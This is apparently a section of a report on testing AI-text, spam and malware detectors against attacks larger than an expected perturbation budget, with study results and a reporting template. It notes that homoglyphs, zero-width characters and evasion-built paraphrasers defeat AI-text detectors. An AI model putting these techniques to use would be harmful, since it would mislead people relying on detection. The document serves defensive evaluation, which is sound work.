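Much of this work uses *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of more than six million texts. *RAID* applies each of its 11 attacks at a single rate, chosen by reading samples and keeping the changes inconspicuous. That is a reasonable basis for an expected budget, since a student handing in an essay needs it to look normal. Homoglyphs and zero-width characters are invisible however many there are, so *RAID* applies them at 100%, which leaves no above-budget rate to test.

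RAID's rate is the share of available changes that an attack makes, not the share of the text that it changes. Shill and Nandi measured the share of text changed for eight of the attacks.

| Attack | RAID's rate | Word positions changed |
|---|---|---|
| British instead of American spelling | 100% | 0.7% |
| Common misspellings | 20% | 1.0% |
| Altered digits | 50% | 1.1% |
| Extra paragraph breaks | 50% | 1.5% |
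| Swapped capitals | 5% | 4.7% |
| Synonyms | 50% | 20.9% |
| Deleted articles ("the", "a", "an") | 50% | 81.6% |
| Paraphrase | 100% | 96.1% |
| Homoglyphs | 100% | not measured |
| Zero-width characters | 100% | not measured |
| Extra spaces | 20% | not measured |

(Deleting one word moves every later word up a place, which presumably explains the 81.6%.)

In RAID, misspelling about one word in a hundred lowered Binoculars' detection rate only from 79.6% to 78.0%, at a 5% false-positive rate. Whether detection would hold if 5% of words were misspelled is unknown. In *Stumbling Blocks*, a handful of typos ruined the accuracy of several older likelihood-based detectors.

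The homoglyph results are for a rate of 100%, so they don't show whether a detector failed after the first few letters were swapped or only once nearly all of them were. Binoculars fell from 79.6% to 37.7%, and Originality, a commercial detector, fell from 85.0% to 9.3%. GPTZero, another commercial detector, only fell from 66.5% to 66.2%. It may clean its input, but outsiders can't check this.

The homoglyph weakness persists in recent tests. Shill and Nandi found that homoglyphs cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 16% at a 1% false-positive rate, and La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Luminol-AIDetect*, also found that Binoculars breaks down. Their detector compares a text's perplexity before and after shuffling its sentences. They tested it against RAID's attacks on machine text, but a detector that flags any text with strange characters could also pass that test.

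Paraphrasing is the RAID attack whose effect has changed most. In 2023, the paraphrasing software DIPPER lowered one detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. When Shill and Nandi tested DIPPER on nine detectors, AUC rose for five of them, but the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell for all nine. Binoculars' AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.93, while its detection rate fell from 74% to 68%. Shill and Nandi note that paraphrasers built for evasion still defeat detectors.

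The original text can affect a detector's score more than an attack does. Binoculars separated one set of ChatGPT texts perfectly from human writing, with an AUC of 1.00, but scored 0.43 on texts from MPT, an older model. The most damaging attack lowered its score by only 0.18. All of RAID's machine texts date from 2023, so a detector's results on current models could differ considerably even without an attack.

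### What the shape of a curve can show

Creo and Pudasaini tested homoglyph substitutions at several rates, in both human and machine-written texts. The table shows the scores of four detectors on news articles. Each score is the correlation between a detector's answers and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Characters replaced | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | All possible |
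|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguGPT | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Binoculars | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Ghostbuster | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| DetectGPT | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

ArguGPT, a RoBERTa classifier, fails completely at 5%, the lowest perturbation rate tested, so its breaking point is somewhere between zero and 5%. Testing at 1%, 2% and 3% would have been more useful than testing at 15% and 20%.

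Ghostbuster declines more steadily as the perturbation rate rises, but the curve can't show whether the scores of all texts shift slightly or those of individual texts change sharply at different rates. In Creanga and Dinu's test, the average score also fell gradually at first, yet individual texts seem to have flipped from almost certainly machine to almost certainly human, each at its own perturbation rate. An evaluator has to look at the scores of individual texts to tell which is happening.

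DetectGPT seems to recover as the perturbation rate rises, and at 15% it does better than with no attack. Creo and Pudasaini explain that it labels more texts human at low rates and almost everything machine-written at high ones. At rates in between, some of its answers happen to be right. Its score without an attack was so low partly because its original threshold suited these articles badly.

In *Stumbling Blocks*, a few trained classifiers got worse and then recovered as the paraphrasing became heavier. Wang and colleagues suspect that the paraphrasing model's style had replaced the original model's, so the classifiers were again detecting machine writing. Whatever its cause, a recovery doesn't protect the operator, because the true worst-case detection rate can't rise as the allowed perturbation increases.

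None of these studies combined several perturbation levels, a fixed false-positive rate, altered human text and cleaned input, so they can't establish a reliable budget margin for any AI-text detector. This gap matters most for synonym substitution, which cleaning can't reverse. Shill and Nandi tested only one level, replacing about 21% of words, so Binoculars could have lost most of its ability to detect AI text at any level below that.

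## Detectors trained against a fixed budget

The usual way to make a detector withstand perturbed inputs is to train it on them. The designer must choose a perturbation budget before training, so a wrong estimate of the attacker's budget affects the detector as well as the test.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training replaces each training example with the most damaging altered version that an attack can find. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, write the objective as

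min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ],

where θ stands for the model's weights, E is the average over the training examples, and S(x) is the set of inputs within the training budget of x. The loss L and the label y are the same as in the attack formulas earlier.

The inner maximum is a fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. The training program takes a small batch of labelled examples and runs a few steps of PGD on each, using the model's current weights. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered examples, which keep their original labels. It repeats this process thousands of times, using a new batch to attack the updated model each time.

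The training objective does not depend directly on inputs outside S(x). Suppose a designer trains a spam filter against changes of up to 10% of the words. One filter might catch all the training spam up to that limit but fail at 11%, while another gives the same scores up to 10% and keeps working until 40%. Both have the same training loss on the spam, so that loss does not favour the second filter. The loss on legitimate emails may even favour the first, because a filter that flags everything within 40% of a known spam email is likely to flag more legitimate ones.

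This training doesn't guarantee robustness inside the budget either. The training attack is short to save time, so a longer or better attack may find changes that it missed.

### A malware detector trained at two budgets

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tests what happens when an attacker exceeds the perturbation budget used in training. The detector it tests, AdvDA, turns each Windows program into an image and classifies it with a ResNet-18 network. To adapt as malware changes, AdvDA retrains every month on a fixed set of older programs and 500 recent ones, learning features that look alike in both groups.

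Versions of AdvDA were trained against changes of up to 2/255 or 8/255 per pixel value, then each was attacked at both levels. The training attack used 5 steps of PGD, and the test attack used 20. Some versions were trained with altered inputs only among the recent programs, others with altered inputs among the old ones too. Each version was adapted to one month's programs and tested on the next month's malware, for five months in 2024.

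The bypass rates below are averages over the five months and over false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The last column is the nominal detection rate.

| Training | Bypass rate at 2/255 | Bypass rate at 8/255 | Detection without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered inputs | 100% | 100% | 70.3% |
| 2/255, recent programs only | 28.6% | 99.9% | 68.4% |
| 2/255, old and recent programs | 3.2% | 75.9% | 66.6% |
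| 8/255, recent programs only | – | 79.5% | 58.8% |
| 8/255, old and recent programs | – | 12.1% | 57.5% |

Against attacks at 2/255, the versions trained at 8/255 generally had even lower bypass rates than those trained at 2/255. The bypass rate also depended on the operating point. For the version in the second row, the bypass rate at 2/255 was 40% with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but 18% with a false-positive rate of 2%, where the threshold is lower and the attacker has to push the score down further.

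Li and colleagues conclude that robustness in this setting is "highly local in perturbation space" and that the training budget must match the expected attack. The first claim fits the third row, where the bypass rate rises from 3.2% to 75.9% when the attacker's budget is four times the training budget. But two test levels are too few to tell whether protection fails just past 2/255 or declines steadily up to 8/255.

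The bypass rates also leave out the malware that a detector misses without any attack. To compare the detectors fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine versions in the study had caught unaltered, which in one month was just 54 files at the strictest operating point. If the same bypass rates applied to everything each version catches, the version trained on old and recent programs at 2/255 would detect about 64% of all malware under the smaller attack and 16% under the larger one. Its counterpart trained at 8/255 would detect about 51% under the larger attack, but at most 57.5% under the smaller one. So the version with the larger training budget probably catches less malware if attackers stay at 2/255, even though its bypass rate there is lower. (These are rough figures, since the malware that every version catches is probably the hardest to disguise.)

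Training with the larger budget took no extra computing time, because both budgets used the same number of attack steps. However, it reduced detection without an attack by 10 to 16 percentage points, compared with at most 8 for the smaller budget. The false-positive rates may not apply to newer software, because the benign programs had no collection dates and the study treated them as unchanging.

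An altered image also may not correspond to a program that runs. For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues used MalGuise, an attack that inserts harmless instructions into a working program and reroutes its function calls through them. MalGuise bypassed the undefended detector only 12.9% of the time. It succeeded over 90% of the time against a different detector that reads raw bytes, so the attack was probably working. Training against pixel changes made little difference, with bypass rates between 10.2% and 15.0%. Training on programs altered by MalGuise lowered the rate to 5.1% or less, but PGD still bypassed the detectors trained this way every time.

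### Training above the expected budget

An obvious response is to train at a larger budget than that of the expected attack. Sridhar and colleagues proposed this in 2022 after training image classifiers at every budget from 1/255 to 12/255. Some earlier methods gave each training image its own perturbation limit but usually kept an overall maximum, so the training objective still didn't cover larger perturbations.

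The table shows the accuracy of their ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD.

| Training budget | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 88.8% | 77.9% | 56.4% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| 4/255 | 88.1% | 79.1% | 65.5% | 36.2% | 15.5% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 76.7% | 68.5% | 48.8% | 31.2% |
| 12/255 | 83.5% | 71.0% | 65.2% | 52.5% | 39.3% |

At each of the first three attack budgets, the best classifier had trained with a larger budget than the attack's. But the largest training budget wasn't always best. Against an attack of 2/255, the classifier trained at 12/255 was 8 points less accurate than the one trained at 4/255.

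Sridhar and colleagues recommend raising the training budget until accuracy under the expected attack starts to fall, then using the last model before the drop. For an expected attack of 4/255, this rule gives 8/255 from the four budgets in the table. It still depends on the expected budget being right. Training at 12/255 instead would lower accuracy by about 3 points at 4/255 but raise it by about 4 at 8/255 and 8 at 12/255, which could suit a designer who doubts the estimate. The best training budget also isn't always clear. Against an attack of 6/255, the classifiers trained at 9/255 to 12/255 were all within half a point.

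These results also help to interpret the malware experiment. The classifier trained at 2/255 lost 78% of the images it had classified correctly once the attack reached 8/255, which is close to the malware detector's 76% bypass rate at the same two levels. The classifier's accuracy fell fairly steadily, from 77.9% at 2/255 to 56.4% at 4/255, 35.3% at 6/255 and 19.4% at 8/255, and the malware detector may well have declined in the same way. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee any protection past its budget, but some usually seems to carry over.

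The effect on clean-image accuracy is harder to judge because the undefended classifier trained for 50 passes through the data and the adversarially trained ones for 200. The undefended classifier was only 85.6% accurate, and six of the 12 adversarially trained ones did better. Among the adversarially trained classifiers, clean-image accuracy fell by about 5 points between budgets of 2/255 and 12/255. On images with ordinary faults such as noise or bad weather, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 69.4%. A detector that has to handle careless typing as well as deliberate evasion could lose accuracy in a similar way.

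The malware study supports part of this, since a larger training budget again helped against larger attacks and reduced nominal detection. It didn't test the 2022 proposal's recommendation of a training budget slightly above the attack's. The proposal's results come from image classifiers, which have no false-positive rate, so they can't show how a larger training budget affects false positives.

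### The Android malware competition

A competition at a 2025 IEEE conference on trustworthy machine learning made the false-positive rate a condition of entry. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe the rules and their winning entry in *DeepTrust*. In the first track, each Android app was represented as a list of about 1.46 million yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a certain permission or contains a certain web address. Entrants trained on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The test used 5,000 harmless and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022.

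The organisers disqualified any detector that flagged more than 1% of the harmless apps. They then measured how much malware the remaining detectors caught when an attacker could change 0, 25, 50 or 100 features per app. The attacker knew the features and could query the detector's score without limit. The detector with the highest detection rate at 100 changes won.

The last two rows of the table are detectors that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues tested but didn't enter.

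| | False positives | 0 changes | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| DREBIN | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| SAdvNet | 1.70% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| XGBoost | 0.12% | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

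DREBIN, a linear classifier from 2014, had the second-best nominal detection of the entrants but caught almost nothing after 25 changes. SecSVM, which is also linear but trained to spread weight more evenly across features, kept 15%. XGBoost's detection also collapsed, although it barely fell in Zaro's tests on network flows.

DeepTrust runs two neural networks in sequence. The first, SAdvNet, was trained against changes of up to 100 features, and the second against up to 75. If the first is confident that an app is malicious, its score determines the result. Otherwise the second network may decide, and if it doesn't, the system falls back on the first. SAdvNet alone had a false positive rate of 1.7%, which would have exceeded the competition's limit. It did better than the full system at 25 changes but worse at 50 and 100.

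DeepTrust's detection rate at 100 changes is 3.7 times SecSVM's, but it still misses four in five malicious apps. Every detector in the table falls below a 50% detection floor somewhere between 0 and 25 changes. The competition tested nothing in that range, so its results don't show how many changes push the winner below the floor.

The test also included no attacks above the budget that the winner, SAdvNet, was trained for. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues tuned its training on simulated attacks of 0, 25, 50 and 100 changes, the same levels the organisers scored, which was sensible under the rules. Tests at 150 and 200 changes would have been more informative about what happens when a defender underestimates the attacker's budget.

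They credit the result to the attacker's confusion. An attacker who sees only the final score can't tell which network produced it, so changes that helped against one may be useless against the next. But if that is the main reason, there may still be changes that evade the detector and that the search failed to find, as with gradient masking. An adaptive attack with access to both networks could try to lower their scores together. Without results from such an attack, 19.9% is best read as an upper bound.

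In a second track, the attacker altered the apps themselves instead of their feature lists, and knew neither the model nor its features. DeepTrust, which was tested outside the official contest, detected 77.7% of these apps, almost the same as without an attack. The best official entrant detected 35.8%. The large gap between DeepTrust's results in the two tracks could be due to the attacker knowing less, the difficulty of changing a working app, or both.

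A separate experiment in the paper shows how adversarial training affected false positives. All three networks below had the same design and flagged an app if its score was at least 0.5.

| Changes allowed in training | False positives | Detection, 0 changes | Detection, 25 changes | Detection, 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38% | 75.4% | 15.3% | 5.2% |
| Up to 75 | 1.06% | 81.4% | 31.4% | 10.0% |
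| Up to 100 | 1.56% | 84.2% | 37.7% | 9.6% |

False positives quadrupled between the first row and the last. Detection of unaltered malware rose too, so part of the apparent robustness comes from flagging more apps, both benign and malicious. The gains would probably be smaller if the networks were compared at the same false-positive rate. Raising the training limit from 75 to 100 brought no improvement at 100 changes, where the two networks differ by only five apps out of 1,250.

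### Detectors whose score cannot fall

Some designers avoid training against a fixed budget by building a monotone detector, whose malicious score cannot fall when an attacker adds content. A defence that works for any amount of added content is attractive because malware writers can add a lot to a program.

Let S be the set of features in a malicious app and let o be whatever the attacker adds. A monotone detector's score f satisfies

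f(S ∪ o) ≥ f(S) for every o.

If the original app scores above the threshold τ, then f(S ∪ o) ≥ f(S) > τ, so the detector still flags the altered app, whatever the size of o. Worst-case detection against additions therefore equals nominal detection at every level, and the detector has no breaking point for any detection floor at or below its nominal rate.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) built such a detector, MalSets, for Android apps in *More Is Never Less*. A neural network turns each feature of an app into a list of non-negative numbers. For each position in the list, the detector keeps only the largest number across the app's features. It then adds up these maxima using non-negative weights.

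Suppose an app has two features, with the lists (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3). The maxima in each position are 0.9 and 0.3, so with weights of 2 and 1, the score is 2.1. If the attacker adds a harmless piece of code with the list (0.2, 0.6), the maxima become 0.9 and 0.6, and the score rises to 2.4. Adding code can never lower a maximum, so it can never lower the score as long as the weights aren't negative.

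Both steps are necessary. If the second weight were −1, the same addition would lower the score from 1.5 to 1.2. Herzog and colleagues tested a version that kept the maxima but allowed negative weights, and their strongest attack evaded it 96.5% of the time. They also tested an ordinary neural network in which only the last layer's weights were made non-negative. The attack succeeded every time, and performance without an attack fell by more than half.

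The proof also assumes that adding content to the program can't lower any feature the detector reads. Gimenez and colleagues show how this assumption can fail. EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features for Windows programs, records each character's share of a program's text. If 20 of 100 characters are the letter "A", adding 100 other characters lowers its share from 20% to 10%. Gimenez and colleagues therefore chose by hand 40 features that are difficult to reduce automatically, such as the number of sections in the program.

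They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that each model had detected, stopping each attack after 60 seconds.

| | AUC, 40 chosen features | Evaded | AUC, EMBER features | Evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.899 | 0% | 0.916 | 18.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 0.690 | 0% | 0.874 | 28.5% |
| Boosted trees | 0.923 | 1.0% | 0.975 | 25.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 0.762 | 0% | 0.927 | 26.5% |

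Most of the measured robustness came from the features. On the EMBER features, the monotone models were no harder to evade than the ordinary ones. On the chosen features, nothing evaded either the monotone models or the ordinary neural network, and the neural network's AUC was 0.21 higher.

The monotone models add a proof that more time wouldn't help an attacker who can only increase the features. The ordinary network's record of zero evasions among 200 programs is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 1.5%, and a longer attack might do better against it. Still, it is doubtful that the proof is worth losing so much accuracy when an ordinary detector on the same features already resists the attacks people have tried.

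### Why monotone detectors lose accuracy

In a monotone detector, no feature can lower a program's score, so none can count as evidence that the program is harmless. Suppose a malicious app asks to read contacts and send text messages, and a messaging app has all the same features plus many that are typical of legitimate software. The messaging app must score at least as high, so the detector can't flag the malicious app without flagging the messaging app too.

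How often this happens depends on how many features the detector can use. Herzog and colleagues found the problem for 32% of malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features. MalSets instead uses a general text encoder, a model that turns any string into numbers, so it can process features that were absent from the training data. This reduced the share to 3%.

The detectors trained on Google Play apps from 2021 and were tested on apps from the 30 months up to December 2024, retraining each month on 400 newly labelled apps. The table compares each ordinary detector with its monotone counterpart by F1, which combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. For example, a detector that catches 38% of the malware and is right in 38% of its alarms has an F1 of 38.

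| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

The attacks could insert up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The strongest attack evaded the ordinary versions of the detectors 96.5% to 100% of the time and never evaded a monotone version. The proof rules out evasion of the monotone detectors whether an attack inserts 100 pieces or 1,000, so attacking them mainly checked that the software was correct.

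MalSets loses less performance than the others and beats most of the ordinary detectors in the study, but its F1 without an attack is still almost 10 points lower than that of its ordinary version. F1 doesn't measure detection at a fixed false-positive rate, so these results can't be compared with the 1% limit of the Android competition.

Retraining narrows the gap between the ordinary version and MalSets under attack. Herzog and colleagues simulated an attacker who altered every malicious app, with some of the altered apps reaching the analysts who label data for the next update. After retraining on those apps, the ordinary version had an F1 of 36.7, less than 2 points below MalSets at 38.4. When the attacker kept changing each app until the detector misclassified it with too much confidence to send it to an analyst, the ordinary version's F1 fell to 30.3, while MalSets stayed at 38.4. If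 attackers alter only a small share of malware, the ordinary version could still be the better detector overall.

### Changes that monotone detectors do not cover

The proof does not cover an attacker who can remove or disguise malicious features. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that this is feasible for Android apps but leave it out of their tests.

Replacing a feature also involves removing one. In an example from Gimenez and colleagues, a Windows program swaps one function for creating files for an equivalent one. The count for the first function falls, and a monotone score can fall with it. Their solution, ERDALT, learns from examples of attacks to combine such features, for instance by adding the two counts so that a swap doesn't change the total. On the EMBER features, it had an AUC of 0.930, and attacks evaded it 4.0% of the time. But it can only learn about swaps that appear in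 its examples, so it has no guarantee against others.

A monotone detector therefore still needs an above-budget test, but the perturbation level should count only the features that the attacker removes or replaces. If the evaluator expects attackers to remove at most five features, the test would continue to 6, 8, 10 and 15 removals, with unlimited additions at each level. Neither study measured detection across such a range, so it is unknown how many removals these detectors can withstand.

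## Reporting the results and deciding on them

The person who decides whether to use a detector often did not test it and may not know that the tester assumed a perturbation budget. A useful report therefore has to state the assumptions and give enough detail for someone else to check the results.

### A reporting template

The tables below fill in a template for an invented spam filter, starting with the facts that apply to the whole test.

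| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected budget | 10% of words |
| Grounds for the budget | Staff collected 300 evasive emails from user reports and manual searches. In 285 of them, the sender had changed at most 10% of the words. The largest change was 18%. |
| Operating point | The filter flagged 104 of 10,000 legitimate emails, a false-positive rate of 1.04% (range 0.8% to 1.2%). |
| Test set | 500 recent spam emails of at least 100 words |
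| Rules set in advance | The detection floor is 80%. A level with more than 25% invalid emails serves only to check the attack. |
| Attacker's knowledge | Complete, including how the filter corrects spelling |
| Attacks | Random synonyms, emails altered to fool a similar filter, a search guided by the filter's score, and a version of that search adapted to the spelling correction |
| Checks on the attacks | Doubling the number of queries added at most three misses at any level. With no restrictions, all 500 emails got through. |
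| Label check | Two reviewers labelled every altered email without knowing the filter's answer, and a third settled disagreements. |

The results for each level go in a separate table. An email counts as missed if any attack got a valid version of it past the filter at that level or a lower one.

| Words the attacker may change | Status | Queries per email | Invalid emails | Valid emails missed | Worst-case detection |
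|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No attack | – | 0 | 10 of 500 | 98.0% ± 1.3 |
| 5% | Within budget | 4,000 | 2 | 30 of 498 | 94.0% ± 2.1 |
| 10% | Expected budget | 4,000 | 5 | 59 of 495 | 88.1% ± 2.9 |
| 12% | Above budget | 4,000 | 8 | 78 of 492 | 84.1% ± 3.3 |
| 15% | Above budget | 8,000 | 15 | 121 of 485 | 75.1% ± 3.9 |
| 20% | Above budget | 8,000 | 30 | 197 of 470 | 58.1% ± 4.6 |
| 30% | Above budget | 8,000 | 90 | 250 of 410 | 39.0% ± 4.8 |
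| 50% | Attack check only | 8,000 | 210 | – | – |

The breaking point is between 12% and 15% of words, so the budget margin is between 1.2 and 1.5. The ranges at 12% and 15% exclude the 80% floor, so sampling error alone is unlikely to have put the breaking point in the wrong interval.

The evaluator should also keep a file with one row for each email at each level, giving the lowest score, the attack that found it, the number of words changed and the reviewers' labels. The file lets others recalculate the table for a different threshold or floor. It may also show which kinds of email the detector misses most. If 41 of the 59 misses at the expected budget were loan offers, the operator might only need to add more loan offers to the training data.

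*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends publishing the code and the trained model as well. It reports that researchers who re-examined a group of published defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. A company with a live spam filter has a good reason not to publish everything, since the altered emails would show spammers how to get past the filter. The company could publish the two tables and give the rest to an independent evaluator.

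The list of attacks can be short, because near-identical attacks with default settings add little.

### Keeping above-budget results out of the headline score

This filter's headline score is 88% worst-case detection when spammers change up to 10% of the words. The results above that budget belong next to it, in a sentence such as "detection falls below 80% somewhere between 12% and 15% of words changed, and to 58% at 20%".

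The headline score measures how well the model detects the attack the operator expects, while the above-budget results show how well it does if the attacker exceeds the expected budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* makes a similar distinction for published defences. If designers claim robustness up to a certain distance, a successful attack beyond that distance is useful research, but it doesn't disprove their claim.

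An average over all the levels, like the area scores described earlier, would depend on the highest level the evaluator tested. For this filter, the average is 83% if the test stops at 20% of words and 77% if it continues to 30%. If the required minimum were 80%, the filter would pass the shorter test and fail the longer one, so a vendor could raise the score by stopping the test earlier.

Merging results across disturbance sizes can also make a detector of industrial disturbances look better than it is, because high scores on the largest disturbances could hide poor performance on the small ones that matter.

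Omitting the above-budget results can also mislead in either direction. A buyer who sees only "88% under attack" won't know that detection falls to 58% if spammers change twice as many words as expected. The omission can also make a good detector look worse than its competitor. In the earlier comparison, filter B was slightly worse than filter A at the budget but much better at twice the budget.

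An average can hide differences between test conditions, even in tests that don't vary the size of the perturbation. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared detectors of text that tries to override a language model's instructions. Larger neural models did best on familiar data and on the main set of unfamiliar data, but a simple word-based model was competitive on a set of difficult cases. No detector was best in every condition, and the results also depended on the threshold.

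### What to do about each result

When detection drops sharply just past the budget, the operator should first recheck the evidence for that budget. The invented filter's detection falls by 30 points when the share of words changed rises from 10% to 20%. In the sample, 5% of the evasive emails exceeded the budget. If those emails were as damaging as the worst attack found at 20%, and the rest were as damaging as the worst at 10%, the filter would detect 86.6% of evasive spam on average. That average would fall to 80% only if about 27% of evasive emails changed 20% of the words.

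The operator could reasonably accept that risk for now and collect a new sample every month. But if software can change 20% of the words as easily as 10%, spammers could switch to 20% as soon as they notice it works. In that case, raising the expected budget is safer. At a budget of 15%, the headline score would be 75%, which is below the floor, so the operator would need to retrain the filter or add another control.

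A retrained detector needs a new test with perturbations larger than the budget used in training. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against testing only with the attack used in training, because the detector may have learned to resist that attack and little else.

If detection declines slowly as the perturbation budget grows, the operator can usually accept the risk and spend money elsewhere. For example, a filter that detects 90% of spam at the expected budget and 85% at twice that budget will lose little if the attacker's budget was underestimated. A filter that falls from 60% to 57% also declines slowly, but it needs retraining because it already misses too much spam within the expected budget.

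If detection collapses only at perturbation levels where most of the altered emails are no longer spam, the test hasn't found a weakness. Retraining on those emails with their original labels could teach the detector to flag harmless messages. Before accepting the result, the evaluator could ask a person to rewrite 50 of the emails at the same level while keeping the advertisement intact. If versions that are still spam get through, the detector does have a weakness at that level, and the automatic attack was too crude to reveal it.

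**No decline under a weak attack.** Suppose detection stays at 95% with up to 30% of words changed, but the attack does no better than random synonym substitution. The operator should treat the detector's robustness as unknown and test it with a stronger attack rather than replace it. If a decision can't wait, it is safest to assume the detector could fail at any level above those a credible attack has tested. If a proof or an exact search shows no decline, the operator can rely on that result for the changes it covers.

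### When another control catches the extreme inputs

A detector doesn't have to catch extreme inputs that a simpler control already catches. If a mail server refuses attachments over 25 megabytes, it doesn't matter how the malware detector behind it handles a file padded to 100 megabytes. In an industrial plant, alarms for out-of-range readings can also catch extreme inputs, although they may catch fewer than their designers expect.

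The control needs testing as well. Suppose the operator of the invented filter adds a rule that quarantines any email with more than 15% of its words missing from a dictionary. At the 20% level, the filter alone missed 197 of 470 valid emails. If the rule catches 150 of those, detection appears to rise from 58% to 90%.

But the attacks behind those 197 misses were designed against the filter alone. A spammer who knows about the rule can use real words instead of misspellings. If a new attack on the filter and the rule together gets 180 emails through, the actual detection rate is 62%, and the rule has added only 4 percentage points.

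The rule also produces false positives. If it quarantines 0.2% of legitimate emails that the filter would have let through, the total false positive rate rises from about 1% to 1.2%. To bring it back down, the operator would have to raise the filter's threshold, which lowers detection at every level. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accepts that a system may refuse very noisy inputs in some settings, but recommends plotting how much this reduces ordinary accuracy.

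Human review is another possible control. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks and defences from the US standards agency NIST, describes a commercial detector of phishing websites that sends uncertain cases to security analysts. This works for altered pages that get an uncertain score but not for those the detector accepts with high confidence, so the evaluator should count the confidently accepted pages separately.

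### Objections to above-budget testing

**The attacks are unrealistic.** Evidence from that phishing detector seems to support this objection. Among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images, rather than calculating the most damaging change as evaluators do.

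But a simple change can still be large. Vassilev and colleagues also report that the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. Some people wore masks and others used pictures or videos of someone else, and none of them had to keep the change small. Like other field data, the phishing sample leaves out the most successful attacks, which may have been more sophisticated.

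A worst-case figure may greatly overstate the damage from typical attackers. Evaluators can add a second curve for simple attacks, tested at the same perturbation levels. They would then have evidence about both clumsy attackers who make large changes and skilled ones who search for the best change.

**How much work the extra tests take.** Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that trying to break a new defence is often difficult and slow, and that evaluations are less rigorous as a result. For the invented filter, though, most of the work goes into building the attacks, which the evaluator needs at the expected budget anyway. The main extra work is labelling the altered emails. If two reviewers each spend 15 seconds on each of 500 emails at four extra levels, they would need about 17 hours in total.

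That may still be too much for a small team, and attacks on large neural networks can take far more computing time than attacks on a spam filter. A team that can't run every test should run strong attacks at the expected budget before adding more levels, since a weak attack gives unreliable results at any level. It could then test just 1.5 and 2 times the budget on 200 emails. This would show a large drop, but wouldn't locate the breaking point precisely.

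The most serious objection is that developers will give up ordinary accuracy, because training at a larger budget lowered nominal detection for the malware detector in the previous section. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that any loss of ordinary accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and the resulting errors do little harm.

Suppose retraining the hypothetical filter would lower detection of unaltered spam from 98% to 95% but raise detection at the 20% level from 58% to 78%, with the same false-positive rate. If 1% of all spam is altered that heavily and the rest is unaltered, overall detection would lose about 3 points on the unaltered spam and gain only 0.2 points on the altered spam. Retraining would be a mistake unless more than about 13% of spam were altered that heavily (3/(3 + 20)), assuming that every missed email does the same harm.

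An above-budget test doesn't oblige anyone to retrain a detector, but its results help a developer decide whether to. Rewarding high scores at extreme levels creates pressure to retrain, which is another reason to keep those results out of the headline score. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy and robustness together and plotting one against the other. A developer can then see whether a new detector improves on the old one or only trades some accuracy for robustness.

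### What official guidance requires

Official guidance on AI robustness gives evaluators reasons to look beyond the expected attack, but few instructions on how to do it.

In NIST's voluntary guidance, Vassilev and colleagues write that a defence's effectiveness depends on how well it withstands both existing and unforeseen attacks, and that researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it. Their discussion of evaluation doesn't specify perturbation levels. An above-budget test covers only the unforeseen attacks that are larger versions of expected ones.

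They also do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because this depends on the application, so setting the detection floor is the operator's responsibility. They think testing before deployment is worthwhile because it can prevent many attacks and make the rest too difficult for some attackers. But they add that organisations relying on models in high-stakes settings may need other protections.

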